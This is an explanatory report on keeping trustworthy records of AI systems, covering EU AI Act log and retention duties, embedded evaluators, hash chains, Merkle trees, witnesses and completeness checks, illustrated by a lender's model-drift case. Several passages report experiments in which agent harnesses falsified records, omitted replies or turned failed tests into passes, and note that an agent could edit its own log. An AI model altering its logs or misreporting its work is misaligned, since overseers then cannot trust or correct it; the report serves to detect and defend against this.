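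In August 2025 a jury held Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash and awarded $243 million against it. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November the company asked an appeal court to set the verdict aside, blaming the driver's recklessness.

Both sides used the recovered data at trial. A video made from the data shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, those distances take 1.9 and 1.3 seconds to cover. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road, and the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car should have warned him.

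Tesla had all four roles, since its car generated the snapshot, its servers held the copy, and only its staff could read or delete that copy. The Highway Patrol unintentionally ended Tesla's sole control by holding data independently, but it needed outside specialists to read that data. The hacker says he could not extract the data from a Tesla that crashed today.

By Tesla's own account, the company had the file but could not find it. If the server's confirmation had also gone to someone outside the company, that person could have told Tesla in 2023 that its search had missed something. The lender could easily do the same by sending its compliance unit a nightly list of the files it has stored.

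### Logs "under their control"

The EU AI Act requires both providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". The providers' duty is in Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the deployers' is in Article 26(6). Both must keep the logs for at least six months. These duties start to apply with the Act's other high-risk duties, in December 2027 for credit scoring.

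Neither article defines control, so which company must keep the logs depends on how the two have set up the system. If the lender runs the vendor's software on its own servers and the vendor has no connection to those servers, the lender must keep the logs. If the vendor hosts the software, the vendor must keep them and the lender must keep any copies it downloads, so both must keep the full logs if each has a complete copy.

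It is hard to say whether a lender controls logs that it could download from the vendor but never does. The lender seems to have control if it can export every entry at will, but not if it can only view a screen of last month's averages. Many contracts will fall between the two. Limiting the duty to logs under a lender's control also benefits lenders with less control, because one that buys only the summary screen has fewer logs to keep. Article 26(5) limits that advantage, since the lender must still monitor the system, which is difficult without logs.

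The duty covers only logs that the high-risk system generates automatically. If the lender measures drift with a separate program, that program's alerts arguably fall outside both articles. The deputy's reason for keeping the model in use certainly falls outside them, because she wrote it herself. A lender could therefore comply with the log-keeping rules and still lose the evidence that anyone noticed the drift.

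Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documentation that financial-services law requires. A bank's logs are therefore kept among documents that its financial supervisor already knows how to request. The requirement does not cover the logs of the bank's software vendor, unless the vendor is also a financial institution.

### What authorities may demand

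Article 26 gives authorities the clearest right to records when a deployer uses AI to identify people from recorded footage. The deployer must document each use in the police file, show it on request to the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority, and send both an annual report. It may withhold sensitive operational data, which could include the details an investigator most needs.

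Other deployers, including the lender, have a general duty under Article 26(12) to cooperate with any action the authorities take to implement the Act, but the paragraph doesn't mention logs, a deadline or a format. Articles 21, 74 and 77 separately cover authorities' access to providers' logs and to documentation. Article 26 requires the lender to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, but doesn't give them a right to see the log.

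A right to demand a record is also little use if the deployer cannot find it. Sharma's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations. Many assumed that the vendor's documentation would cover their own duties. Most mid-sized companies had a retention policy, but often could not show that it covered their AI systems or that anyone knew how to retrieve the logs. Some teams could not list their AI systems until another department mentioned a tool it was trying out. This is one consultant's experience with his own clients, so it cannot show how common the problem is. A lender can check itself in an afternoon by asking its staff to produce the complete record of one refusal from last spring.

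### A supply chain of three companies

Suppose the lender replaces its own model with a service from a software vendor. The vendor's program sends each applicant's bank statements to a language model that a third company hosts, and the language model returns a figure for monthly income. The program then estimates the probability of default and sends the loan officer a recommendation.

| Company | What it can normally see | What it lacks unless another company supplies it |
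|---|---|---|
| Model company | Requests, replies and the exact version of the model that answered | The purpose of the request and the lender's decision |
| Software vendor | Its instructions to the language model, the income figures, the estimates and its own software versions | The exact version of the language model, the officers' overrides and the repayments |
| Lender | Applications, recommendations, officers' decisions and repayments | The instructions, the income figures and the date of any change to the language model |

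In June, the model company changes the software that runs the model, and the model starts omitting irregular payments from its income figures. The lender sees that more self-employed applicants are being refused. The vendor sees lower income figures, which might be accurate. The model company has the date of the change but no reason to connect it with loans. To find the cause, an investigator would need records from all three companies and a way to match their entries.

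The vendor is the provider of this system and the lender is the deployer. The model company is neither, as long as it supplies only a general-purpose model, so Articles 19 and 26(6) do not require it to keep the only log that shows when the change happened. The vendor can ask for that log in its contract, though a small vendor has little bargaining power over a large model company.

The lender can narrow the gap through its own contract with the vendor. The contract should require the vendor to attach the lender's decision identifier to every request, deliver the full log each night, pass on any notice of a change to the language model, and hand over all remaining records before the contract ends. The handover matters because vendors often delete a former customer's data, and the lender may be leaving because the service went wrong. If the model company gives no notice of changes, the vendor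 can still detect many of them by running the same tests every day.

For an agent, the company that builds it has to design the logging, because only that company can make the agent's software record each input, tool call and result. It should also give users a readable list of what the agent did for them. The lender, as deployer, decides how much detail its use requires, protects the log from alteration and has someone watch for alerts. When several agents work together, the operator of the software that passes tasks between them is best placed to keep their records linked, because only it sees every hand-over.

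This leaves a gap when no single company runs that software. If the lender's income agent asks an accounting firm's agent for an applicant's invoices, each company can log its own half of the exchange, but neither has a clear duty to match the two. They would have to agree beforehand on a shared identifier and on who answers an investigator's questions. The program that looks for drift should not depend on an agent's own reports, because an agent that has gone wrong may also describe its work inaccurately.

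### Who could hold an external record

| Holder | Independence | Cost | Confidentiality | Speed of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate internal unit, such as compliance | Independent of the model team but not of top management | Low | High, since the data stay in the company | Hours for the board, longer for outsiders |
| Contracted custodian | Moderate, since the lender pays it and can replace it | Moderate | Good if the custodian holds only encrypted files | Hours or days, if the contract lets a regulator ask directly |
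| Auditor | Moderate, for the same reason, though professional rules help | High for each visit | Good | Slow between audits |
| Regulator | High in relation to the lender | High for the public, with records arriving from every lender | A single leak could expose many lenders' customers | Immediate for the regulator, often slow for an applicant |
| Public log | High after publication | Low for short entries | None | Immediate for everyone |

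Storage is cheap. If each of the lender's 2,000 monthly applications takes up one megabyte, a year's records come to 24 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick. Most of the expense is paying staff to check that files arrive, answer requests and make sure old files still open.

An internal unit is enough for many purposes. It would have protected the August alert from routine deletion by the model team. It is a much less convincing safeguard when the risk committee itself is under investigation, because the head of compliance may owe her job to the people whose decisions the record describes.

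A contracted custodian is more independent only if the contract makes it so. If it must follow the lender's instructions, the lender can order it to delete everything. The contract should therefore let the regulator request files directly and require a second party, such as the board's audit committee, to consent to any early deletion. Encryption lets the custodian store files it cannot open. But if only the lender has the key, the lender can prevent everyone else from reading them, so someone the lender does not employ should hold a second key.

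Auditors are better suited to reading the records than to holding them, because they usually visit at intervals and examine samples, and may have no copy of the week that later matters. A regulator has the strongest claim to independence from the lender, but it has its own interests to protect. If it received the August alert and did nothing, it would hold the evidence of its own inaction. A public log avoids dependence on any one holder, but the lender could publish only entries that contain no personal data or trade secrets, such as the date of a new model version or the number of unresolved alerts.

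The lender could use both, keeping full records in its compliance unit and sending an outside custodian a daily copy of the alerts, thresholds, baselines and responses. The copy would be small and contain little about individual applicants, but it would include most of what a regulator would need to find out who knew about the drift. The regulator could then ask the compliance unit for individual files. For a lender of this size, this seems a better use of money than paying an outsider to store everything.

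### Evaluators inside AI companies

Developers of the most advanced AI models have begun to let outsiders read internal records. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* compares the promised access to an employee's. Evaluators could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

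Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access. Tests of a finished model shortly before release come too late for problems that arise while the company is already using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. Apollo was working to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the outcome. But its argument about procedures is sound, because no test of the lender's model would reveal that the deputy had ignored an alert.

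The two companies have started with different arrangements. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, a business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic also gave employee-level access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

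OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September.

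Permission to read records does not include permission to disclose what they contain. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence the month before. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

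The companies have reason to be cautious, since an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a competitor. But another person told Reuters that the details a company most wants to protect can be the ones outsiders need to judge a model's risk. A regulator that saw a notice of major redactions by OpenAI could use its own powers to ask for the missing material.

Even if an evaluator had full employee-level access, the company would still control the storage and deletion of its records. If the evaluator reads an alert in October and the company deletes it in December, a court three years later may have only the evaluator's description of it. The contract could prevent this by requiring the company to send a custodian a copy of every record the evaluator cites, including any the company redacts from the published report.

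## How an altered or incomplete record is detected

A custodian's copy protects a record only once the custodian receives it. If the lender sends its copies at midnight, someone has almost 22 hours to alter the 02:11 alert, and the custodian will then store the altered version.

The lender's own staff could lower the alert's severity, delete the alert, or write a reason in December and date it 12 August. An intruder could remove the traces of a break-in. An AI agent could change its own log if its permissions cover the folder that holds the log. Faulty software may also fail to write an entry.

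Engineers call a record tamper-evident if a reader can detect later changes to it, even if nothing prevents them. This protection covers only entries written before an intruder takes full control of the computer. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) points out that no logging method can guarantee the truth of what the computer writes after that.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not prescribe a method for guarding against altered or incomplete records. A log that someone could have altered without leaving a trace can still have evidential value, because an investigator can compare it with other records, but a lender that cannot rule out alteration will find it harder to persuade a court. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, whose writer is developing a log-signing product, goes too far in arguing that such a log has no evidential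 value.

### A chain of four entries

The basic tool is the cryptographic hash, also called a digest. The widely used SHA-256 function turns an input of any length into 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same digest, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second input with the same digest. In a hash chain, the software calculates each digest from the new entry and the digest before it:

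digest of entry n = H(entry n, digest of entry n − 1)

H is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value, which is the word "GENESIS" in the software Ojewale and colleagues built. The table shows four of the lender's August entries, with invented four-character codes in place of real digests.

| Entry | Content | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
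| 1 | 02:10, override rate 4.9% | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:11, alert 0812 sent, second-highest grade | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 09:40, deputy acknowledges the alert | a94b | 3f60 |
| 4 | 11:15, deputy keeps the model in use and orders a blind sample | 3f60 | d218 |

Suppose that in December someone changes the alert to the lowest grade. An auditor then recalculates the digests, starting with entry 1. Entry 1 still gives 7c1e, but entry 2 gives e057 and the log has a94b, so the auditor can see that something has changed. The culprit could replace a94b with e057, but entry 3 would then fail the check because the software calculated its digest from a94b. Correcting entry 3 would make entry 4 fail. If the culprit recalculated all three digests, the chain would be consistent again, but it would end in 8b3d instead of d218.

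Recalculating the chain takes very little time. *AuditWeave* (2026), a paper on a logging tool for AI-assisted work, reports about 44,600 chained events a second on one processor core. At that speed, someone could rewrite a million entries in about 22 seconds. A chain therefore doesn't stop an owner who can write to the whole file from altering the record. *aiAuthZ* (2026), on a control system for AI agents, acknowledges that an auditor can detect a complete rewrite only by comparing the chain with a digest held externally. If someone outside the model team received the digest d218 on 12 August, they can detect the rewrite when the chain gives 8b3d for the fourth entry. The 32-byte digest commits the lender to all four entries without revealing any of them.

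Detecting even a crude change at the end of a chain requires an outside digest, because no later entry depends on the last one. Bindschaedler and colleagues altered or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. A plain chain exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry. Cutting off the last 50 entries would also go undetected, because the remaining chain would pass every check.

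### Keeping a digest elsewhere

Anyone outside the model team's control can keep the latest digest, and the lender should send it often. If the lender sends it only at midnight, someone can rewrite the day's entries before then without detection. Sending it hourly reduces that window to an hour and uses only 768 bytes a day.

An outside digest also limits backdating. A timestamping authority is a service that signs a digest together with the current time, which proves that the entries behind it existed by then. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on sealed records of agents' work, uses such timestamps and traces the idea of linking them by hashes to Haber and Stornetta. If the lender's deputy head of model risk writes a reason in December and dates it 12 August, she cannot insert it among the August entries without creating a mismatch with the digest the authority signed in August. But she could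 still write a reason at 17:00 and date it 11:15 the same day if the next timestamp is at midnight.

A digest can show that an entry is missing but cannot restore it. Write-once storage reduces the risk of loss by preventing anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on such storage sufficient for internal audits. However, the lender's administrators may still choose the settings and pay for the account. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that readers of a protected log must still trust the operator if the operator runs it. Write-once storage also preserves false entries, and it can block a deletion that the law requires.

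Bindschaedler and colleagues post their digests on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. They estimate that posting one digest for every 100 events costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. They recommend using a blockchain when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral holder. The lender and its regulator can agree on one in advance, so a blockchain would add little for them.

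### Merkle trees and Certificate Transparency

An auditor of a hash chain has to process every later entry to check one old entry against today's digest. A Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs, makes this check much faster. Its best-known use is in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that verify websites' identities. An authority can still issue a certificate to the wrong person, who may then be able to impersonate a site, but the logs let site owners look for certificates they never requested. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe the mechanism in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an experimental specification, and note that it could be used to log any kind of data.

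By 1 September, the lender's log has three more entries, including the result of the blind sample. The tree for all seven looks like this, with each digest named after the entries it covers:

```
                    1–7
                /         \
            1–4             5–7
           /   \           /   \
        1–2     3–4     5–6     7
        / \     / \     / \
       1   2   3   4   5   6
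```

The software calculates a digest for each entry. It then hashes digests 1 and 2 together to get 1–2, and 3 and 4 together to get 3–4. It hashes those two results together to get 1–4, and continues until a single digest, the root, remains. Before hashing, it puts one marker byte in front of each entry and a different one in front of each pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as an entry.

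An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. Suppose the regulator has the root and wants to check entry 4, the deputy's decision. The lender sends the entry and digests 3, 1–2 and 5–7. The regulator hashes the entry, combines the result with digest 3 to get 3–4, combines that with 1–2 to get 1–4, and combines that with 5–7. If the result matches the root, entry 4 is in the log exactly as the lender sent it, and the regulator has not had to read the other six entries.

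Doubling the number of entries adds only one digest to the longest proof. A log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels of pairing, so a proof needs 20 digests, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Checking the oldest entry in a chain of that length would mean processing 537 megabytes, at 512 bytes per entry. An applicant could therefore receive the entry for her own refusal with a proof small enough to email, and check it without seeing anyone else's data.

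A consistency proof shows that a log has changed only by having entries added to the end. Suppose the regulator saved the root of the first four entries on 12 August. On 1 September the lender supplies the new root and the digest of entries 5–7. If the regulator combines the saved root with that digest and gets the new root, the first four entries are still present, unchanged and in the same order. If the regulator had saved the root of the first three entries, the proof would need four digests (3, 4, 1–2 and 5–7), because the regulator must rebuild both the old root and the new one. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, Laurie and colleagues' formula gives a maximum of 21 digests.

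When a Certificate Transparency log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp promising to add the certificate within a fixed time. If the certificate never appears, anyone who has the timestamp can prove that the log failed to add it. Separate programs called monitors fetch every new entry and look for suspicious ones. The lender's monitoring software could get a similar receipt for each alert and keep it apart from the log. An investigator who found the receipt but no alert would know that the log had accepted the alert and later lost or removed it.

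### Two versions of one log

A lender could show its regulator a log that contains the August alert and show its board a version without it. Each version would have a valid root, and all its proofs would work. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator can do this and suggest that readers compare the roots they have received, but do not specify how. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, neither hash chains nor Merkle trees alone exposed any of ten such splits, while comparison with an externally posted root exposed all ten.

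Independent witnesses make that comparison routine. In Mih's (2026) proposal for logs that an organisation keeps on its own computers, a witness is a party other than the operator. It receives signed roots, checks that they are consistent with earlier ones, and then adds its own signature. It needs only roots and consistency proofs, so it never sees an applicant's data. According to the *tlog cosignature* specification, readers can require a minimum number of these signatures before they trust an inclusion proof.

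The minimum number of signatures that readers require determines how many witnesses a dishonest lender would have to corrupt. If there are n witnesses and readers require q signatures, two conflicting roots can both reach the minimum only if at least 2q − n witnesses sign both. With five witnesses, that is one witness if the minimum is three and three witnesses if the minimum is four. However, with a minimum of four, readers can't verify new roots when two witnesses are offline.

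The calculation assumes everyone relies on the same five witnesses. According to a message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that develops such logs, if two readers trust entirely different witnesses, the log can show each group a different tree without anyone noticing. Another message on the list adds that a witness can confirm only that nobody has shown it a conflicting version. A witness's first signature proves little because it has no earlier root to compare against. The lender's regulator and board should therefore agree on a list of witnesses in advance.

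### Events that nobody recorded

If the monitoring software had never written the August alert, the chain, root and witnesses' signatures would all still be valid. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that such methods cannot show that a log is complete. As in Li and colleagues' argument about drift, two different histories can leave the same log. An agent that followed every rule can have the same log as one that also took a forbidden action and left it out.

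In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed that a hash chain can fail to detect a record that was false when written. They tested coding agents, which are run by software called a harness. The harness passes messages between the agent's model and its tools and usually writes the only record. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain and had the harness falsify its record as it ran. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, but a separate log of the traffic between harness and model exposed the falsification each time.

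Records also had omissions when nobody had interfered with them. SWE-agent, an unmodified harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. For this or a related reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, though all 19 records looked complete.

Reading a record carefully is a less reliable way to detect changes than comparing it with a second record. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and gave the originals and the altered copies to AI models and people. The model that best distinguished between them flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

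An organisation can look for missing entries in several ways.

**Sequence numbers** reveal missing entries. If the log jumps from entry 1,041 to entry 1,043, one is missing. aiAuthZ includes the number in each entry's digest, so anyone who renumbers the entries must also rebuild the chain. A lost event leaves a gap only if the software numbered it before it was lost. The lender could number applications when the phone app receives them, before the scoring model runs. An application that crashes the model would then leave a gap.

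A **heartbeat** is an entry that the software writes at regular intervals even when nothing has happened. After running its 40 nightly tests, the lender's monitor could write "40 tests run, no alerts" and send this to the compliance unit, which would investigate if nothing arrived by 03:00. Without a heartbeat, a night with no alerts looks the same as one when the monitor was broken. But the part that sends heartbeats can keep working after another part has failed, so the lender could also submit a clearly marked test application every hour and check that it reaches the log.

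A network gateway, the computer that outgoing traffic passes through, can keep an independent record if another team runs it. That record can include messages that the monitored system leaves out of its own log, but it is complete only if traffic has no other way out. In one set of 84 runs, Dai and colleagues blocked every connection except the one through their recorder, and no outside connection succeeded.

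**Reconciliation** means comparing two parties' records in both directions. Suppose the lender's log has 1,993 decisions for a month, and the company that prints its decision letters has a record of 2,000 letters. If every logged decision matches a letter, seven letters have no log entry. Checking in the other direction could find a log entry without a letter, which might be an invented decision or a letter that was never sent. Equal totals don't prove that the records match, because one missing entry and one invented entry cancel out.

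A mismatch between records doesn't show what caused it. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, an email gateway shows four external messages from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log has only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. To find out which happened, an investigator would need another record, such as the identifier of the program that connected to the gateway.

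Dai and colleagues tested two-way comparison on two sets of records that their checking software had not processed before. It found 109 of 115 alterations in the first set and 64 of 66 in the second, for which they had fixed every rule in advance. In the second set, the check for invented or changed text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In the first set, however, the software wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exceptions named beforehand. That number fell to one only after the researchers had read the records and added exceptions. The study covers only five harnesses and coding tasks of at most seven minutes.

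In the hardest test, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record, so the log of model traffic also showed a pass. A separate log of the programs that had run still contained the failure code, which exposed all 11 cases. The lender should therefore compare its log with something close to the final effect, such as printed letters or bank payments, as well as with messages between its own programs.

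Certificate Transparency offers a stronger incentive to log every record. Laurie and colleagues expect that browsers will eventually refuse certificates that no log has accepted, so an authority would gain nothing by leaving a certificate out. Similarly, the lender's bank could refuse to pay out a loan without a receipt from the log, and the printing company could refuse to post a letter without one. However, a fault in the log would then stop lending. An alert involves no letter or payment that could be withheld, but the scoring service could require a receipt for the previous night's monitoring results before starting each morning.

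### Erasing content and keeping the digest

If the lender put an applicant's income directly into a hash chain, deleting it would break the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore store the content separately in encrypted form and chain only a short record that includes its digest. The lender can later erase the content without breaking the chain. aiAuthZ does much the same and adds an entry for the erasure, so an investigator can tell an authorised deletion from an unexplained loss.

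A plain digest can still reveal the income. If an applicant's monthly income is a whole number of euros up to 20,000, anyone with the digest can hash all 20,001 possibilities in less than a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, the software adds a salt, a long random value, to the income before hashing. The lender stores a different salt with each applicant's content and deletes both together. After that, nobody can test a guess against the digest unless a copy of the salt survives in a backup.

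Erasing an encryption key instead of the content requires similar care. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the software calculates each event's key from a key for the whole batch. Deleting only the event's key doesn't erase the data, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate the event's key. The batch key comes from a master key, so it is also recoverable while the master key exists. With 100 events in a batch, erasing one applicant's data this way would also mean re-encrypting the other 99 events. An independent random key for each applicant would be simpler.

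Whether the remaining digest is personal data depends on what else survives. EU data protection law covers information that someone could link to a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. While the lender has the income and the salt, it can make that link, so the digest is still personal data for the lender. Once every copy of both is gone, the digest by itself is effectively a random number. The log entry may still contain an application number or the time of the decision, which could identify the applicant through another file. aiAuthZ presents erased content and an unbroken audit history as compatible. Bindschaedler and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the legal effect depends on the jurisdiction, the linkability of the remaining details and the retention policy. Their caution seems right, because a valid chain is no evidence that the lender has removed every identifying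 detail.

### What it costs, and the standards so far

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their 2026 system on one computer, recording 10,000 simulated agent actions in each of 30 runs. The full system took a median of 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. About one event in 100 closed a batch and took up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the software had to prepare and sign a blockchain transaction. Chained recording in AuditWeave, also from 2026, took 93 times as long as adding an item to a plain list in memory, but only about 22 microseconds per event (44,600 events a second).

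If each of the lender's 2,000 monthly applications produced ten entries, the slower system would need 10 megabytes and about seven seconds of computing time a month, most of it spent closing the 200 batches. In both cases the developers measured their own software, mostly on artificial workloads, but even a hundredfold error would not matter to the lender. A second record costs more. In one of Dai and colleagues' sets of runs, the outside log took 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked. The lender would also have to pay people to look after the keys and investigate mismatches.

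The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, is developing shared formats. Its supply chain working group designed an architecture in which a company signs a statement about a product and a transparency service registers the statement. The IETF published the architecture as a proposed standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. The group's status page, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, lists a companion document on software interfaces as being with the editors. A format for one kind of receipt was on the IETF steering group's agenda for 17 December 2026.

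None of these documents is specifically about AI, but a separate IETF draft adapts the architecture to AI agents, with signed and chained receipts that record what an agent did, for whom and under which policy. Registering the receipts with an outside service is meant to expose split versions and missing final entries. Mih's proposal for locally kept logs with outside witnesses dates from August 2026 and expires on 4 March 2027 unless renewed. Anyone can submit such drafts, so they do not imply IETF endorsement.

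An IETF working group backs a third draft, on identity management for AI agents. Zhao reports that it requires audit records to be tamper-evident, although a draft creates no legal duty. The draft's seven compulsory fields include the action the agent requested but omit details such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore meet the draft's minimum and prove that an agent had emailed an applicant's bank statements, but not show who received them.

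## How long records must be kept

A digest can prove that an entry once existed, but an investigator usually needs the entry itself. If the lender's software deletes the August log on schedule, the evidence is lost even though nobody tampered with it. The retention period is how long an organisation must or may keep a record before deleting it. EU law sets a short minimum for logs and a long one for documentation, so a company that keeps records only for the minimum periods could delete the evidence of what a system did years before it deletes the system's manual.

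### Minimum periods in EU law

The first five rows of the table come from Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the EU AI Act with the July 2026 amendments. The other rows come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop models with many possible uses. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, hosts the code's *Transparency Chapter* and its part on safety, which covers models with "systemic risk".

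| Rule | Who keeps it | What they keep | Minimum period | Counted from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 18 | Provider | Technical and quality-management documentation, declaration of conformity, certifiers' decisions | 10 years | System's placing on the market or entry into service | Applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | 6 months, or longer if the purpose requires | No starting point stated | Same dates |
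| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | 6 months, or longer if the purpose requires | No starting point stated | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 22 | EU representative of a foreign provider | Technical documentation, declaration, any certificate, provider's contact details | 10 years | As for Article 18 | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 23 | Importer | Instructions for use, declaration, any certificate | 10 years | As for Article 18 | Same dates |
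| Code, Measure 9.4 | Signatory | Information gathered on serious incidents | 5 years | Date of the document or the incident, whichever is later | Voluntary |
| Code, Measure 10.1 | Signatory | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safety measures | 10 years | Model's placing on the market | Voluntary |
| Code, Measure 1.1 | Signatory | Earlier versions of the model's documentation | Until 10 years have passed | Model's placing on the market | Voluntary |

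The six-month rule is most naturally read as applying to each log entry separately. A company that keeps only the minimum would then have a rolling window, losing the oldest day's entries as it adds a new day's. If other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, sets a different period, that period takes precedence over the one in either log article. The lender should also check the periods in financial-services law, which governs its record-keeping.

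The ten years in Article 18 begin when the system reaches the market, and the article does not extend them for systems that stay in use. If customers use a system for 12 years, its provider could discard the technical documentation after ten, while the system is still producing logs that someone might need to compare with that documentation. Article 18 also requires a provider to keep its written procedures for monitoring the system in use, because these are part of its quality-management documentation, but it does not mention the measurements that the procedures produce.

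Documentation is also better protected than logs if a provider goes bankrupt. Each member state must decide how authorities can still obtain the documents if this happens before the ten years are over, but Article 19 has no equivalent rule for logs. If the lender's software vendor hosted the only full log and went out of business, the lender would have to rely on its contract.

Measure 9.4 of the code comes closest to covering drift signals. After a serious incident, signatories must gather, among other information, patterns from their monitoring that they can reasonably assume are connected to it, such as data on near misses. If an incident happens on 1 March and the signatory writes its analysis of the causes on 1 September, it must keep the analysis for five years from 1 September. But the signatory can identify a connected pattern only after the incident, and it may have deleted the measurements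 by then.

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, reports the European Commission's view that early signs of an incident are often scattered, short-lived and easily overwritten by the time a provider learns of the incident. The Commission therefore considers it essential to track and document them beforehand. This means an organisation has to choose how long to keep ordinary drift measurements before it knows which of them will matter.

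The code is less specific about how long signatories should keep records of their reasons. Under Measure 10.1, they keep descriptions of the model and its evaluations for ten years. They are also expected to "keep track" of their key decisions and the justifications for some of their methods, but the measure sets no separate period for these and lets signatories compile them when the EU's AI Office asks. A company that compiles a justification several years later already knows how its decision turned out.

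California requires employers and other covered organisations to keep employment records, including data from automated decisions, for at least four years, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The rules took effect on 1 October 2025 and cover software that helps people decide on recruitment, hiring and promotion. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) presents them as clarifying how existing discrimination law applies to AI. The EU AI Act also treats recruitment as high-risk, but its minimum for keeping logs is six months.

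### Deriving a period from purpose

An organisation can work out its own period by adding three intervals:

retention period = time until the outcome + time to detect drift + time for a complaint or inquiry to arrive

Suppose the lender judges its loans after 12 months, needs two more months to notice that too many borrowers are defaulting, and allows six months for a complaint or a regulator's inquiry. It then needs to keep each log entry for 20 months. If it kept entries for only six months, it would erase the entry for a July loan by January, six months before it could judge the loan. By the time it knew which borrowers had defaulted, it could no longer look up what the model had estimated for them or whether an officer had opened the file.

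The August alert would have the same problem. The lender calculated its 4.9% override rate from applications between 13 July and 11 August. Under a strict six-month schedule, it would have erased all of them by mid-February. A regulator who asked about the alert in March could read that 98 of 2,000 recommendations were overridden, but could not check the count or identify the applicants.

How long records must be kept depends on the type of decision, because label delay varies. For fraud and for loans that run to the end of their term, the table uses the upper ends of Solozobov's ranges. The other intervals are the same illustrative two and six months.

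| Decision | Until the outcome | To detect drift | For a complaint or inquiry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a card payment is fraudulent | 6 months | 2 months | 6 months | 14 months |
| Whether a borrower will default within a year | 12 months | 2 months | 6 months | 20 months |
| Whether a borrower will repay a three-year loan | 36 months | 2 months | 6 months | 44 months |

Solozobov adds that reports of suspected money laundering can take years to resolve, so no single period would suit every department of a bank.

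The two months for detection depend on the size of the drift. If the lender grants 1,300 loans a month and expects 5% of the borrowers to default, the number of defaults among one month's loans has a standard deviation of about eight. A rise to 7% adds 26 defaults, more than three standard deviations, and would stand out in a single month's loans. A rise to 5.5% adds only six or seven a month, so the lender needs about 13 months of loans before the excess reaches three standard deviations. To examine the earliest affected loans, it would then need 12 + 13 + 6 = 31 months of records. The lender has good reason to keep records this long, because a small shift can affect many people before anyone notices it.

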